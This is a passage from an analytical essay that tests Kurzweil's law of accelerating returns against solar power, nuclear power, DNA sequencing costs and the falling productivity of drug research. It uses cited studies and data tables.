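This addition can make the law almost impossible to refute. If a field counts as an information technology only once it starts to improve rapidly, any slow field can be excluded as not yet being one. To test the claim, we need a definition that doesn't depend on the growth rate.

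The most natural definition covers technologies that store, transmit or process information. Eight of Triulzi and Magee's 30 technologies clearly fit, and their median doubling time is two years, compared with about six and a half years for the other 22. The restricted claim therefore holds on average, with exceptions on both sides. Electrical communication improved by only 15 percent a year between 1858 and 1983, slightly less than capacitors. LED lamps and industrial 3D printers improved about as fast as integrated circuits, although they produce light and solid objects.

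A wider definition would account for more of the fast technologies, but it would also include slow ones. Counting everything made from semiconductors would add LEDs, but also solar panels, which improved by only 10 percent a year. Counting everything that engineers design with computers would add most modern machinery, including combustion engines, which improved by 6 percent a year.

Information technologies follow the same kind of curve as other technologies. Nagy and colleagues found the same general pattern of exponential improvement in beer production as in computer hardware, but at a lower rate. If Kurzweil's feedback loop between better tools and better designs makes information technology improve exponentially, he still needs to explain why brewing does too.

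Kurzweil's claim that other fields become information technologies could still be tested if he named a field in advance, chose a measure of its results, and predicted when that measure would start doubling every year or two. DNA sequencing is a promising example, since its cost fell by 57 percent a year in Farmer and Lafond's data. But sequencing produces information, so its progress doesn't show that medicines, which have to work in a patient's body, will improve as quickly.

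For example, suppose a treatment costs $100 to develop, with $50 spent on computing and $50 on laboratory work and trials. If computing costs halve every two years and the other costs stay the same, the total falls to about $52 after ten years and $50 after twenty. Cheaper computing cuts the total by nearly half in the first decade but by only 3 percent in the second. For the total to keep falling exponentially, laboratory work and trials would have to become cheaper too.

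## Solar power and nuclear power

Solar panels and nuclear reactors both generate electricity, and neither stores, transmits or processes information. But Kurzweil treats them differently. In 2011 he used his law to forecast that solar power would soon meet all the world's energy needs, yet in his 2012 reply to Modis he dismissed nuclear power as irrelevant to the law. According to Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil*, his reason for the solar forecast was that the nanotechnology behind better panels progresses exponentially, as computer speed does.

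### Eight doublings to 100 percent

Kurzweil explained the forecast in a 2011 interview with the journalist Lauren Feeney. He said solar power supplied half a percent of the world's energy and had doubled every two years for twenty years. Eight more doublings would bring it to 100 percent in 16 years. He added "another couple of doublings" for rising demand, which extended the forecast to 20 years, or 2031.

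Eight doublings imply a starting share of 1/256, or about 0.4 percent. The two extra doublings allow for demand to quadruple in twenty years, which is generous, since world energy supply grew by 1.7 percent in 2025 and would take about 80 years to quadruple at that rate.

Kurzweil kept to this forecast for years. The economist who quoted an early version in Econlib (2008) doubted it. He argued that the doubling would stop if engineers failed to make solar power cheap at scale and should speed up if they succeeded, so twenty years of doubling every two years would take a lot of luck. In Solar Power World's *Futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts solar industry dominance* (2016), Kurzweil put solar at 2 percent, "right on schedule", with six doublings, or 12 years, to go. All three versions give dates between 2027 and 2031.

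Solar panels worldwide produced about 65 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2011. That was about 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, so Kurzweil's half a percent was roughly right for electricity. But most energy reaches people as petrol, gas, coal and other fuels. Solar power made up only about 0.05 percent of all energy, so it would need eleven doublings to reach 100 percent, rather than the eight needed from half a percent.

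The next table compares actual output with a doubling every two years from 2011. The figures from 2015 onwards come from *Global Electricity Review 2026*, by the British energy think tank Ember.

| Year | Doubling every two years | Actual solar output |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 65 TWh | 65 TWh |
| 2015 | 260 TWh | 256 TWh |
| 2022 | 2,900 TWh | 1,333 TWh |
| 2025 | 8,300 TWh | 2,778 TWh |

Kurzweil's forecast held almost exactly for four years. After 2015, output doubled about every 2.9 years, growing 27 percent a year instead of the 41 percent his forecast required. By 2025 solar power was about three years behind his curve, which is still a good result for a fourteen-year forecast. Until about 2020, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, usually expected yearly installations to level off, but they kept rising.

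How much solar power still has to grow depends on what we count as energy. Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts solar power at 8.7 percent of electricity in 2025. It also puts total energy supply at just over 600 exajoules, of which the 2,778 TWh of solar generation reported by Ember, or 10 exajoules, is 1.7 percent. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, explain why the 1.7 percent understates solar power. Total supply includes all the heat in coal, oil, gas and nuclear fuel, about two-thirds of which is wasted, but only the electricity from solar power. Counting energy as users receive it avoids this problem. Electricity is only about 22 percent of that energy, however, so solar power's share is still about 1.9 percent.

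| Share of | Solar power in 2025 | Doublings left to 100 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 8.7% | 3.5 |
| Energy delivered to users | 1.9% | 5.7 |
| Total energy supply | 1.7% | 5.9 |

Solar therefore needs nearly six more doublings to supply all energy, about as many as Kurzweil counted in 2016. He will miss his dates by a wide margin, mostly because he used solar's share of electricity as the starting point for a prediction about all energy.

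Solar growth may also be slowing again. For a total to grow by a constant percentage, the yearly additions must grow by that percentage too. pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026) reports the IEA's estimate that 605 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity were added in 2025, only 12 percent more than the year before. Xinhua's *Global electricity demand to accelerate as renewables become largest electricity source* (2026) reports the IEA's forecast that solar output will rise by about 600 TWh in 2026, roughly as much as in 2025, which would reduce the growth rate from 30 percent to 22 percent. If output keeps rising by 600 TWh a year, its growth will be linear.

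Solar power also has a limit that computing never had, because panels produce most of their electricity around midday and so compete with each other for the same hours of demand. Batteries can move some of this output to the evening, and Ember reports that their cost fell by 20 percent in 2024 and 45 percent in 2025. The batteries installed in 2025 could shift 14 percent of that year's new solar generation to other hours. Sánchez Molina (2026), in *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says*, puts this share at 34 percent for 2026. Kurzweil could fairly call the growth of batteries a second S-curve that starts as the first one, solar, matures.

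### Cost per watt and the amount installed

Kurzweil's forecast switches between two curves. He told Feeney that an iPhone was twice as good as one from two years earlier at half the cost, and that the same was happening with solar energy. The iPhone comparison is about price-performance, but the doubling he cites is in the total amount of solar energy.

Installed solar capacity grew much faster than the capacity a dollar buys. In the records that Farmer and Lafond analysed, the cost of a module (a finished panel) fell by about 10 percent a year, so the capacity a dollar buys doubled about every seven years. Installed capacity grew from a little over 1 GW in 2000 to about 40 GW in 2010, or roughly five doublings. A dollar bought perhaps two or three times as much panel by the end of that decade, so most of the growth came from people spending more.

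The difference also matters for forecasting. Costs can keep falling as long as engineers find savings, but an energy source's share of the world's energy cannot exceed 100 percent, and its growth will slow long before it reaches that limit.

Solar module prices have recently fallen faster than the old trend. Farmer and Lafond's central forecast for 2023 was $0.30 a watt. By the end of that year, Chinese factories were exporting modules for about $0.12 a watt, near the bottom of the forecast's 95 percent range. Overbuilding explains part of the drop, since many manufacturers were selling at a loss.

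Solar buyers also pay for more than the module. In *An Analysis of Residential PV System Price Differences Between the United States and Germany*, Joachim Seel, Galen Barbose and Ryan Wiser (2014) found that a home system cost about twice as much in the United States as in Germany in 2011, although both countries bought modules on the same world market. Much of the gap came from finding customers, obtaining permits and inspections, and slower installation. Local permitting can therefore raise the price of an installed system even though it has little effect on the world price of modules.

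### Who paid for cheap panels

Solar power was far too expensive for ordinary electricity customers in 2000, so its growth had to start with someone willing to overpay. Japan had begun subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. Germany went much further with its Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000, which required grid operators to buy solar electricity at a fixed price for twenty years, an arrangement known as a feed-in tariff. The tariff was initially about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the wholesale price. A homeowner or farmer could borrow against that guaranteed income.

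The tariff created orders that paid for new factories. At first, prices fell less than the experience curve would suggest, because German and Spanish demand outran the supply of purified silicon. Module prices stayed near $4 a watt between about 2004 and 2008. New silicon plants and many new module factories then came into production together, and the price fell below $1 by 2012. As modules got cheaper, each euro of subsidy bought more capacity, which brought in more buyers and led to larger factories.

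Most of the new factories were in China. Shi Zhengrong, who had trained in Australia, founded Suntech in 2001 with money from investors linked to the city of Wuxi. Other local governments soon offered solar firms cheap land, tax relief and help with credit, and state banks lent heavily to them. At first these firms exported nearly everything they made, so German feed-in tariffs and Chinese loans both supported their production. When European governments cut their feed-in tariffs, and the United States and the European Union restricted Chinese imports, China introduced its own feed-in tariff and became the firms' main customer. It installed nearly 61 percent of the world's new solar capacity in 2025.

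Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules*, analyzed why module costs fell between 1980 and 2012. More efficient modules accounted for almost a quarter of the fall. Public and private research mattered most over the whole period, and after 2001 economies of scale became nearly as important. They conclude that policies to expand the market played a key part, because larger sales paid for private research and larger factories. This is Kurzweil's second feedback loop, in which improvement attracts money that speeds further improvement, except that the early money came through legislation.

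German households paid much of the early cost through a surcharge on their electricity bills, from which the government largely exempted heavy industry. Manuel Frondel, Christoph Schmidt and Colin Vance (2012), in *Germany's Solar Cell Promotion*, estimated the subsidies at about €100 billion and called the policy an "unfolding disaster". It was a very expensive way to supply Germany with electricity. But Frondel and his co-authors counted costs and benefits within Germany, and most of the benefit went to people who bought panels later and elsewhere. Investors in panel manufacturers also lost money. Suntech defaulted on its bonds in 2013, after several German and American manufacturers had gone bankrupt.

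Solar power grew quickly in Pakistan after others had paid to make it cheap. Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports that it rose from 3 to 22 percent of the country's electricity in four years, and that the government cancelled gas shipments as a result. Kurzweil was right that once solar power was cheap, people would choose it "because of the economics", whether or not they cared about the environment.

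Kurzweil's account of the earlier stage is weaker. When Feeney asked whether political gridlock might stop the growth, Kurzweil answered that such things do not affect his law. He acknowledged that solar power still needed subsidies in most places, but thought that "behind all that chaos is this very smooth progression". Growth was much less smooth in individual countries. Germany installed more than 7 GW a year from 2010 to 2012, then cut its tariffs, and installed less than 2 GW in 2014. Spain installed more than any other country in 2008, but almost stopped the next year after its government capped the subsidy. World growth continued because Italy, Japan and above all China increased their support as others withdrew it, so the smooth world curve depended on many countries' policies happening not to fail at the same time.

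### Nuclear power's fast start and long plateau

Nuclear power once grew about as fast as solar power does now. The first nuclear stations to supply a public grid opened in the 1950s in the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. We can compare growth across the decades using the oil company BP's long record of world energy.

| Period | Growth in output | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
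| Nuclear, 1970–1980 | 9-fold | 25% |
| Nuclear, 1980–1990 | 2.8-fold | 11% |
| Nuclear, 1990–2000 | 1.3-fold | 2.6% |
| Nuclear, 2000–2025 | 1.1-fold | 0.3% |
| Solar, 2015–2025 | 11-fold | 27% |

Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at 17.5 percent in 1996 and has since halved, to 8.8 percent. Extending the trend of the 1970s would have put it at 100 percent by the mid-1990s. *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026) gives these figures in its summary of that year's *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*. Jim Green is a long-standing opponent of nuclear power, but the counts are not much disputed. The world had 438 working reactors in 2002 and 411 in July 2026. Nuclear power generated only 40 TWh more in 2025 than in 2006, and output outside China fell by 14 percent over those years.

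Solar power overtook nuclear power globally in about 2025. Bellini (2026), in *Solar surpasses nuclear power globally for first time*, cites the status report, which dates the crossover to 2025, but the Energy Institute's figures still show nuclear slightly ahead. The status report excludes the electricity reactors use themselves, which probably explains the difference.

American reactor orders peaked around 1973, but output kept growing long afterward because reactors take many years to build. Most of the reactors that came online in the 1980s had been ordered during the earlier boom. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between the 1973 peak and a new round of projects in the 2000s.

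### Why reactors became more expensive

Solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them, but reactors became more expensive in several countries as those countries built more of them. Researchers usually compare overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if the builder could finish it in one night and pay no interest.

*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compiles overnight construction costs, which exclude interest, for 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs fell at first, then rose steeply for reactors begun from the late 1960s onwards. The most expensive were those still unfinished in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Costs rose much less in France and fell in South Korea. Lovering and her co-authors conclude that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency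 to become more expensive.

Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied in 2017 that overnight cost leaves out the interest that builds up during long delays, which is a large part of what went wrong, and that nobody had independently verified the South Korean figures. Both objections are sound, and they make the size of the Korean saving uncertain. They weaken the contrast with the United States much less, because that contrast is very large.

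The physicist Bernard Cohen, who supported nuclear power, blamed regulation for the rise in American construction costs. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), he writes that new requirements during the 1970s increased the steel in a plant of a given size by 41 percent and the length of piping by 50 percent. Changing the rules during construction raised costs further, because builders had to tear out finished work and wait for new drawings while interest accumulated. If a half-built plant has already cost $2 billion, a four-year delay at 12 percent interest adds more than $1.1 billion.

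In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues found a wider set of causes. Between 1976 and 1987, more than half of the cost increase came from what they call soft factors, such as supervising labour. Safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors. Productivity on recent building sites was up to thirteen times lower than the industry had expected. Later plants of a given design also tended to cost more than the first, the reverse of an experience curve.

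Low productivity and regulation overlap as explanations for the rising cost of American reactors, because a crew that has to wait for an inspector counts as unproductive. Still, given the findings, looser safety rules alone probably would not have kept the reactors cheap.

France had conditions that American builders lacked. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government committed itself to nuclear power, and one state-owned utility, EDF, ordered long series of similar reactors. *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) nevertheless estimated that the real cost per unit of capacity more than tripled between the first and last reactors. *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2015) used figures that the state auditors had since published and found a much smaller increase. Costs fell when EDF repeated the same model, but EDF kept moving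 to larger models, which cost more per unit of capacity, and safety improvements raised costs further.

South Korea first bought foreign reactor designs, then settled on a standard one and built it repeatedly, usually in pairs and with the same firms. Keeping its reactors cheap may have weakened safety checks. In 2012 and 2013, investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, and the government had to shut down several reactors.

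The nuclear industry also loses experience when it stops building. At Vogtle in Georgia, two reactors budgeted at about $14 billion cost more than $30 billion and came into service about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024. They were the first in decades that American firms had started and finished. France had similar trouble with its Flamanville reactor, which joined the grid in 2024, twelve years late. Once the industry shrinks, builders have to train new workers and suppliers for each project, which makes the next order less likely.

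### Opposition, runaway growth and flat demand

Public opposition stopped some reactors. Austrians voted in 1978, by 50.5 percent to 49.5, not to start a finished plant at Zwentendorf, and it has never run. A utility on Long Island spent more than $5 billion on the Shoreham plant, but gave it up without ever selling its power commercially, after the county refused to take part in an evacuation plan. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany closed its last three in 2023. Evans and Nam write that the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 ended nuclear power's growth as a share of the world's energy.

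Modis suggests a more unusual explanation, based on plotting each energy source's share of the world market on a scale that turns S-curves into straight lines. The shares of wood, coal, oil and natural gas all rose or fell gently over many decades. Nuclear power's share passed 1 percent in the mid-1970s and then climbed much more steeply. He thinks this abnormal speed may have caused accidents and provoked environmentalists, whose opposition then brought nuclear power back towards a normal slope. In his view, environmentalists "behave more like puppets" of deeper forces, and society regulates itself without anyone intending it.

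As further support, Modis cites American deaths from car accidents, which stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year from the 1920s for about six decades, despite enormous changes in cars, roads and laws. He infers that society tolerates a certain level of deaths, and that when deaths rose above it in the 1960s, someone would have campaigned for safety even if Ralph Nader hadn't.

The idea that fast growth provokes resistance is plausible, and it is close to the objection from culture. But Modis's evidence for a natural rate is weak. He says he drew the normal line for nuclear power by analogy with other fuels rather than by fitting it to data. The same chart, first drawn in 1988, showed gas replacing oil and coal fading away, but coal reached a record 166 exajoules in 2025, more than a quarter of all energy. The American death rate from car accidents has fallen to about half its old level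 since 1980. Modis attributes the decline to a shift to air travel, but Americans now drive far more miles than they did in 1980.

Solar power is a better test of whether fast growth alone provokes resistance. It has grown at least as fast over the past ten years as nuclear power did in the 1970s, and has just passed the 1 percent at which Modis starts his nuclear curve. Some neighbours oppose solar farms and some governments tax imported panels, but solar power has met nothing like the opposition to reactors. People feared radiation, accidents, waste and the link with nuclear weapons, and they would have feared these even if nuclear power had grown more slowly.

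Cost and demand offer another explanation that doesn't depend on a change in public feeling. American electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year until 1973, and utilities ordered plants expecting this to continue. Growth then slowed to 2 to 3 percent. At 7 percent a year, demand rises 97 percent in ten years, but at 2.5 percent it rises only 28 percent. Most of the planned plants had no customers, and utilities cancelled many coal-fired plants as well as nuclear ones. Interest rates also rose above 10 percent, which hurt nuclear power because most of its cost comes before a plant sells any electricity. France kept building through the 1980s, with opponents of nuclear power largely shut out of the decision, and ended up with more reactors than it needed.

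The order of events supports this explanation for the United States. Costs were rising by the late 1960s and orders collapsed after 1973, but the Three Mile Island accident didn't happen until 1979. Opposition still made things worse, because lawsuits and new rules lengthened construction while interest rates were high. Plausibly, slower demand would have ended the boom anyway, and opposition and regulation did more to prevent a recovery.

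Engineers in the 1970s expected ordinary reactors to give way to breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use. Resistance may also have prevented this. The US Congress stopped funding the Clinch River breeder in 1983, and the French government announced in 1997 that it would close Superphénix, which protesters had fought for two decades. But breeders were expensive and unreliable, and uranium had turned out to be plentiful, so buyers would have had little reason to choose them even without opposition.

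### The revival and the demand from data centres

Government support for nuclear power has grown again. In 2023, more than twenty countries pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. In 2025, Belgium repealed its law to phase out nuclear power, and President Trump set a goal of quadrupling American capacity by 2050. World capacity reached a record 375 GW in mid-2026.

The data centres that run AI and other online services have created a commercial reason to revive nuclear power. Their owners want electricity at all hours and can pay more for it than most customers. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner closed for economic reasons in 2019 and is now preparing to restart. Meta made a similar agreement in 2025 to keep a reactor in Illinois open. Google and Amazon have backed firms developing smaller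 reactors.

So far, this demand has done more to preserve old reactors than to build new ones. Evans and Nam report that data centres used 788 TWh in 2025, 130 TWh more than the year before. Nuclear output rose by about 30 TWh over the same period, and solar output by 636 TWh. Four reactors joined the grid in 2025 and seven closed permanently. *The state of nuclear power in 2026* (Quiggin, 2026) attributes only one final investment decision to the 2023 pledge, for two reactors at Sizewell C in England, which will start up in the late 2030s at the earliest. Quiggin, an Australian economist, is a nuclear sceptic, and counting final investment decisions is a strict test of a pledge made only three years ago. But greater public support can't quickly replace the suppliers and trained crews that the industry lost over forty years.

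### Public choice and the growth rate

Solar power is good evidence that public choices can raise a growth rate. Yearly installations in Germany and Spain rose and fell with each country's feed-in tariff, although both countries could buy the same panels throughout. Nuclear power is evidence that public choices can also hold growth back. France and the United States began with closely related reactors, but France, whose government committed itself to them, now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while the United States gets less than a fifth.

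Comparing solar power with nuclear power is less conclusive, because they differ in much more than public support. In 2025, the world added more than a billion solar panels (605 GW) and four new reactors. A panel factory can see the result of a process change within weeks, whereas a reactor builder may wait ten years to learn from a mistake. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson et al., 2020) compared many energy technologies and found that those with small units tend to spread and become cheaper faster. Solar power might therefore have grown much faster than nuclear power even if the public had liked both equally.

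Size also affects how much resistance a technology meets. A homeowner can put solar panels on a roof, but a reactor needs the consent of a regulator, a government and usually local residents who are suspicious of it. A reactor failure can also force a town to evacuate, whereas a panel that fails just stops producing electricity. The apparent cultural preference for solar power is therefore partly a response to the size and risks of the two technologies.

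Timing also complicates the comparison. Nuclear power reached its fastest growth just before demand slowed in rich countries and interest rates soared, while solar power grew during years of cheap borrowing and rapidly rising demand in Asia. Reactors might have fared considerably better in solar's period, but they would still have been harder to build than panels.

Solar power may now lose some of its advantage. Panels have become so cheap that much of the remaining work is connecting them. In the Energy Institute's review, the consultancy Kearney warns that grids and storage aren't growing as fast as solar generation. Batteries are made in factories, as panels are, but a long transmission line crosses many people's land and, like a reactor, needs many permits.

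## DNA sequencing and new medicines

Medicine has a larger version of the mismatch in solar power, where panels became cheap much faster than grids could expand to carry their electricity. Since 2001, the cost of sequencing a person's DNA has fallen faster than the cost of computing, yet the amount drug companies spent on each new medicine rose for sixty years. Kurzweil treats cheap DNA sequencing as evidence that medicine is becoming an information technology and will soon improve as quickly as computers.

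### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA, began in 1990 with a fifteen-year schedule. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil recalls critics who pointed out that the work would take thousands of years at the speed possible at the time. Researchers announced a draft in 2000 and finished in 2003, two years early. Kurzweil (2006) explains in *The near-term inevitability of radical life extension and expansion* that the amount of DNA they could sequence doubled every year while the cost halved. At that pace, a project that is 1 percent complete needs only seven more years.

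The critics' linear forecast failed badly, but much of the acceleration was planned. Researchers spent the early years mapping the genome and improving their machines, and began full-scale sequencing only in 1999. The share of the genome in draft form then rose from about 10 percent to more than 90 percent in roughly fifteen months. It doubled more than three times, while the cost of sequencing probably fell by less than half. Most of the jump came from running more machines. The public project also brought its deadlines forward to compete with Celera, a private company that the biologist Craig Venter had launched in 1998 to sequence the genome first.

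### The cost of a genome

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked costs from 2001 to 2022 at the sequencing centres it funds. Its figures cover labour, chemicals, overheads and machines, but not interpreting the results. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* notes that the figures are not adjusted for inflation.

| Period | Cost per genome at start | Cost per genome at end | Time to halve |
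|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 – October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | 5 months |
| October 2011 – October 2015 | $7,700 | $1,250 | 1.5 years |
| October 2015 – May 2022 | $1,250 | $525 | 5.3 years |

From 2001 to 2022, the cost of sequencing a genome halved every fourteen months on average, which is close to Kurzweil's figure of one year. But it never fell at that rate for long. If it had halved every year from 2001, a genome would have cost about $88,000 in October 2011 and $57 in May 2022. The actual cost was far below Kurzweil's curve in 2011 and nine times as high as the curve in 2022. By the end of the period, sequencing was improving more slowly than computer chips.

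Sequencing costs fell fast after 2007 because the method changed, much as Kurzweil's theory of paradigms would predict. The older machines used Sanger sequencing, which separates copies of a DNA fragment by length in a fine tube. The new machines fixed millions of fragments to a surface and read them all at once. Many did this by photographing each fragment as it took up one fluorescent DNA letter at a time. The institute's centres switched in January 2008.

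From 2004 the institute gave universities and companies about $230 million in public grants to develop cheaper sequencing methods, and publicly funded laboratories were also the main customers. Two Cambridge chemists developed the most successful method and founded Solexa with venture capital. The American firm Illumina bought the company in 2007. The new machines replaced the old ones with hardly any resistance because laboratories wanted more data from a fixed budget and research laboratories needed no regulator's permission to change machines.

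Illumina came to hold about four-fifths of the sequencing market. It had roughly 70 cents left from each dollar of sales after production costs, and its patents kept a Chinese rival, MGI, largely out of the United States. In 2019 the US competition authority sued to stop Illumina from buying Pacific Biosciences, a smaller competitor, and the companies abandoned the deal. The slow decline in sequencing costs after 2015 is consistent with Illumina facing little pressure to cut prices, although labour and other costs that fall slowly must also have contributed.

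Competition returned in 2022, when MGI settled its patent dispute with Illumina and a new firm, Ultima Genomics, promised a $100 genome. Illumina announced a machine that could sequence a genome for $200, a price that Komadina's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs* dates to 2023. Ultima advertised $80 in 2025. These prices are not comparable with the institute's. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* explains that even the "$1,000 genome" counted only the chemicals. Still, the timing supports Kurzweil's view that competition drives prices down, though it also shows that a technology market can go for years without much competition.

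### New drugs per billion dollars

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues divided the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year by the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending. They found that the number of drugs per billion dollars had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards to contrast it with Moore's law in computing.

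If the productivity of drug research halves every nine years, it falls a hundredfold in sixty years. Scannell repeats that figure in a later essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. By 2010, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, each new drug took $2.17 billion of research, including failures. The blog extends the curve to 2329, when a single drug would cost more than the whole world produces. It calls this extrapolation ludicrous, but the original curve was about as long and regular as many of Kurzweil's.

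The number of new drugs stayed between about 20 and 30 a year until around 2010, while spending rose sharply. In Kurzweil's second feedback loop, success attracts money and the money speeds up improvement. The drug industry attracted the money, but its output did not grow.

Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes.

"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" lists competition from old drugs as the first cause, and compares it to writing pop songs in a world where every Beatles record is free and nobody tires of them. When a patent expires, other firms sell the same drug, often at about a tenth of the price. These generic copies grew from a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90 percent now. Kurzweil's speech-recognition firm could not give away software two generations old, but a blood-pressure pill from 1985 works as well as it ever did. A new pill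 has to be enough of an improvement to justify its price, so companies turn to diseases such as Alzheimer's, where research has mostly failed.

"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" calls the second cause of that decline the "cautious regulator" problem. After each drug disaster, regulators ask for more evidence of safety, and they rarely relax the rules when nothing goes wrong. The requirements therefore accumulate, and trials become larger, longer and more expensive.

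The third is a tendency to throw money at research. The first company to launch a type of drug can earn so much that adding staff and projects seems worthwhile, and for decades managers could afford to.

The fourth is too much faith in basic biology and mass screening. Companies learned to make and test far more chemicals, but a chemical that works on an isolated protein often fails in a patient. In a later essay, Scannell gives this problem more weight and argues that the quality of laboratory tests matters more than the number of chemicals tested.

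A simple model shows why. Suppose that laboratory scores and real benefits to patients both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r between them. The expected benefit of the highest-scoring candidate is then

r × M,

where M is the average highest score among all the candidates, in standard deviations. M is about 3.2 for 1,000 candidates and 4.4 for 100,000. If r is 0.5, testing a hundred times as many candidates raises the expected benefit only from 1.6 to 2.2. If r also falls to 0.37, because researchers have moved on to diseases with poorer laboratory tests, the whole gain disappears. Screening can therefore become exponentially cheaper without making drugs much better.

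### What caution costs and prevents

The drug industry seems to fit the objection from culture closely. Society delays new medicines, then pays generously for the successful ones. Reuters found that the median list price of new drugs launched in the United States in 2024 was more than $370,000 a year. In one quarter of 2025, Eli Lilly sold over $10 billion of a single compound, tirzepatide, for diabetes and obesity.

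These rewards kept research going while its productivity fell. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its research spending, but research spending exceeded profits by the time of Scannell's later essay. He finds that rising profits made up for rising research costs until about 2000, and that returns to investors then fell to roughly the level of other industries.

The share of the decline that came from caution is harder to establish. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell from about 42 a year before the law to 16 a year after it. But when the FDA reviewed some 3,400 products already on sale, it judged about 1,050 of them ineffective. Part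 of the fall in productivity was therefore the loss of drugs that did not work.

A single tightening of the rules would also have produced a one-time drop rather than a steady halving every nine years. Caution could explain the whole decline only if regulators had kept tightening the rules at about the same pace for six decades, and they did not always do so. In the late 1980s AIDS activists demanded earlier access to experimental drugs, and in 1992 the FDA formally began approving some drugs on early laboratory signs of benefit. That year Congress also let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, which cut waiting times substantially. Approvals rose for a few years as the FDA cleared its backlog, and then the decline resumed.

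The anti-cholesterol drug torcetrapib shows the harm that caution can prevent. In *Reprogramming Biology*, published in Scientific American in about 2006, Kurzweil used it as an example of the new, rationally designed medicine. It sharply raised "good" cholesterol, and he wrote that it had been effective against clogged arteries in mid-stage trials. Pfizer then tested it on about 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease, but stopped the trial in December 2006 because more of those taking the drug were dying. In the final count, 93 people who took it had died over about eighteen months, compared with 59 in a comparison group of the same size. At that rate, there would be about 3,000 extra deaths a year for every million similar patients.

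Torcetrapib affected its target enzyme and cholesterol as its designers intended, so a simulation based on the same understanding would probably have predicted that the drug would work. Researchers found out that it didn't by testing it in patients, so this kind of caution should not be counted as resistance to innovation.

Regulators can still be too cautious. They are blamed when a bad drug kills patients, but hardly anyone can identify the patients who died waiting for a good one. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, tried to weigh the two kinds of harm. The usual statistical standard allows a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, they calculated that the best threshold would be between about 24 and 28 percent. For prostate cancer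 it was below 2 percent, stricter than the usual standard. The results depend on how they valued each harm, but they suggest that the same standard can be much too cautious for one disease and slightly too lax for another.

Covid-19 vaccines show how much faster testing can go when governments pay for speed. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised it eleven months later, after a trial with about 30,000 people. Governments had ordered doses in advance, so companies could overlap the trial stages and build factories before they knew the results. Infections were also common enough to show quickly whether the vaccine worked. Few diseases allow such quick results. A drug meant to slow Alzheimer's, for example, has to be tested for as long as the disease takes to progress.

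The cultural objection explains only part of Eroom's law. Excess caution delayed some drugs and raised the cost of most, but Scannell gives more weight to the success of older drugs and to poor laboratory models of the diseases that still lack good treatments. Both are problems for Kurzweil's view, which expects competition to speed up innovation. In medicine, competition from cheap, effective older drugs makes developing new ones less profitable.

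### The recovery and AI-designed drugs

The decline in new drugs approved per research dollar stopped around 2010. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since then, and the FDA centre that reviews most new drugs approved 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025. Research budgets also grew, so approvals per dollar rose by less. Doubling approvals per dollar would undo only nine years of the earlier decline, and returning to the 1950 level would take nearly seven doublings.

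Cheap sequencing has contributed to the development of new medicines by helping researchers find patients whose disease comes from the same faulty gene. Scannell notes that laboratory models of such diseases are relatively good. But these diseases are often rare, so each new drug now has fewer eligible patients. In 2024, just over half of new drug approvals were for rare diseases. Genetics has helped much less with common illnesses, in which single genes matter less.

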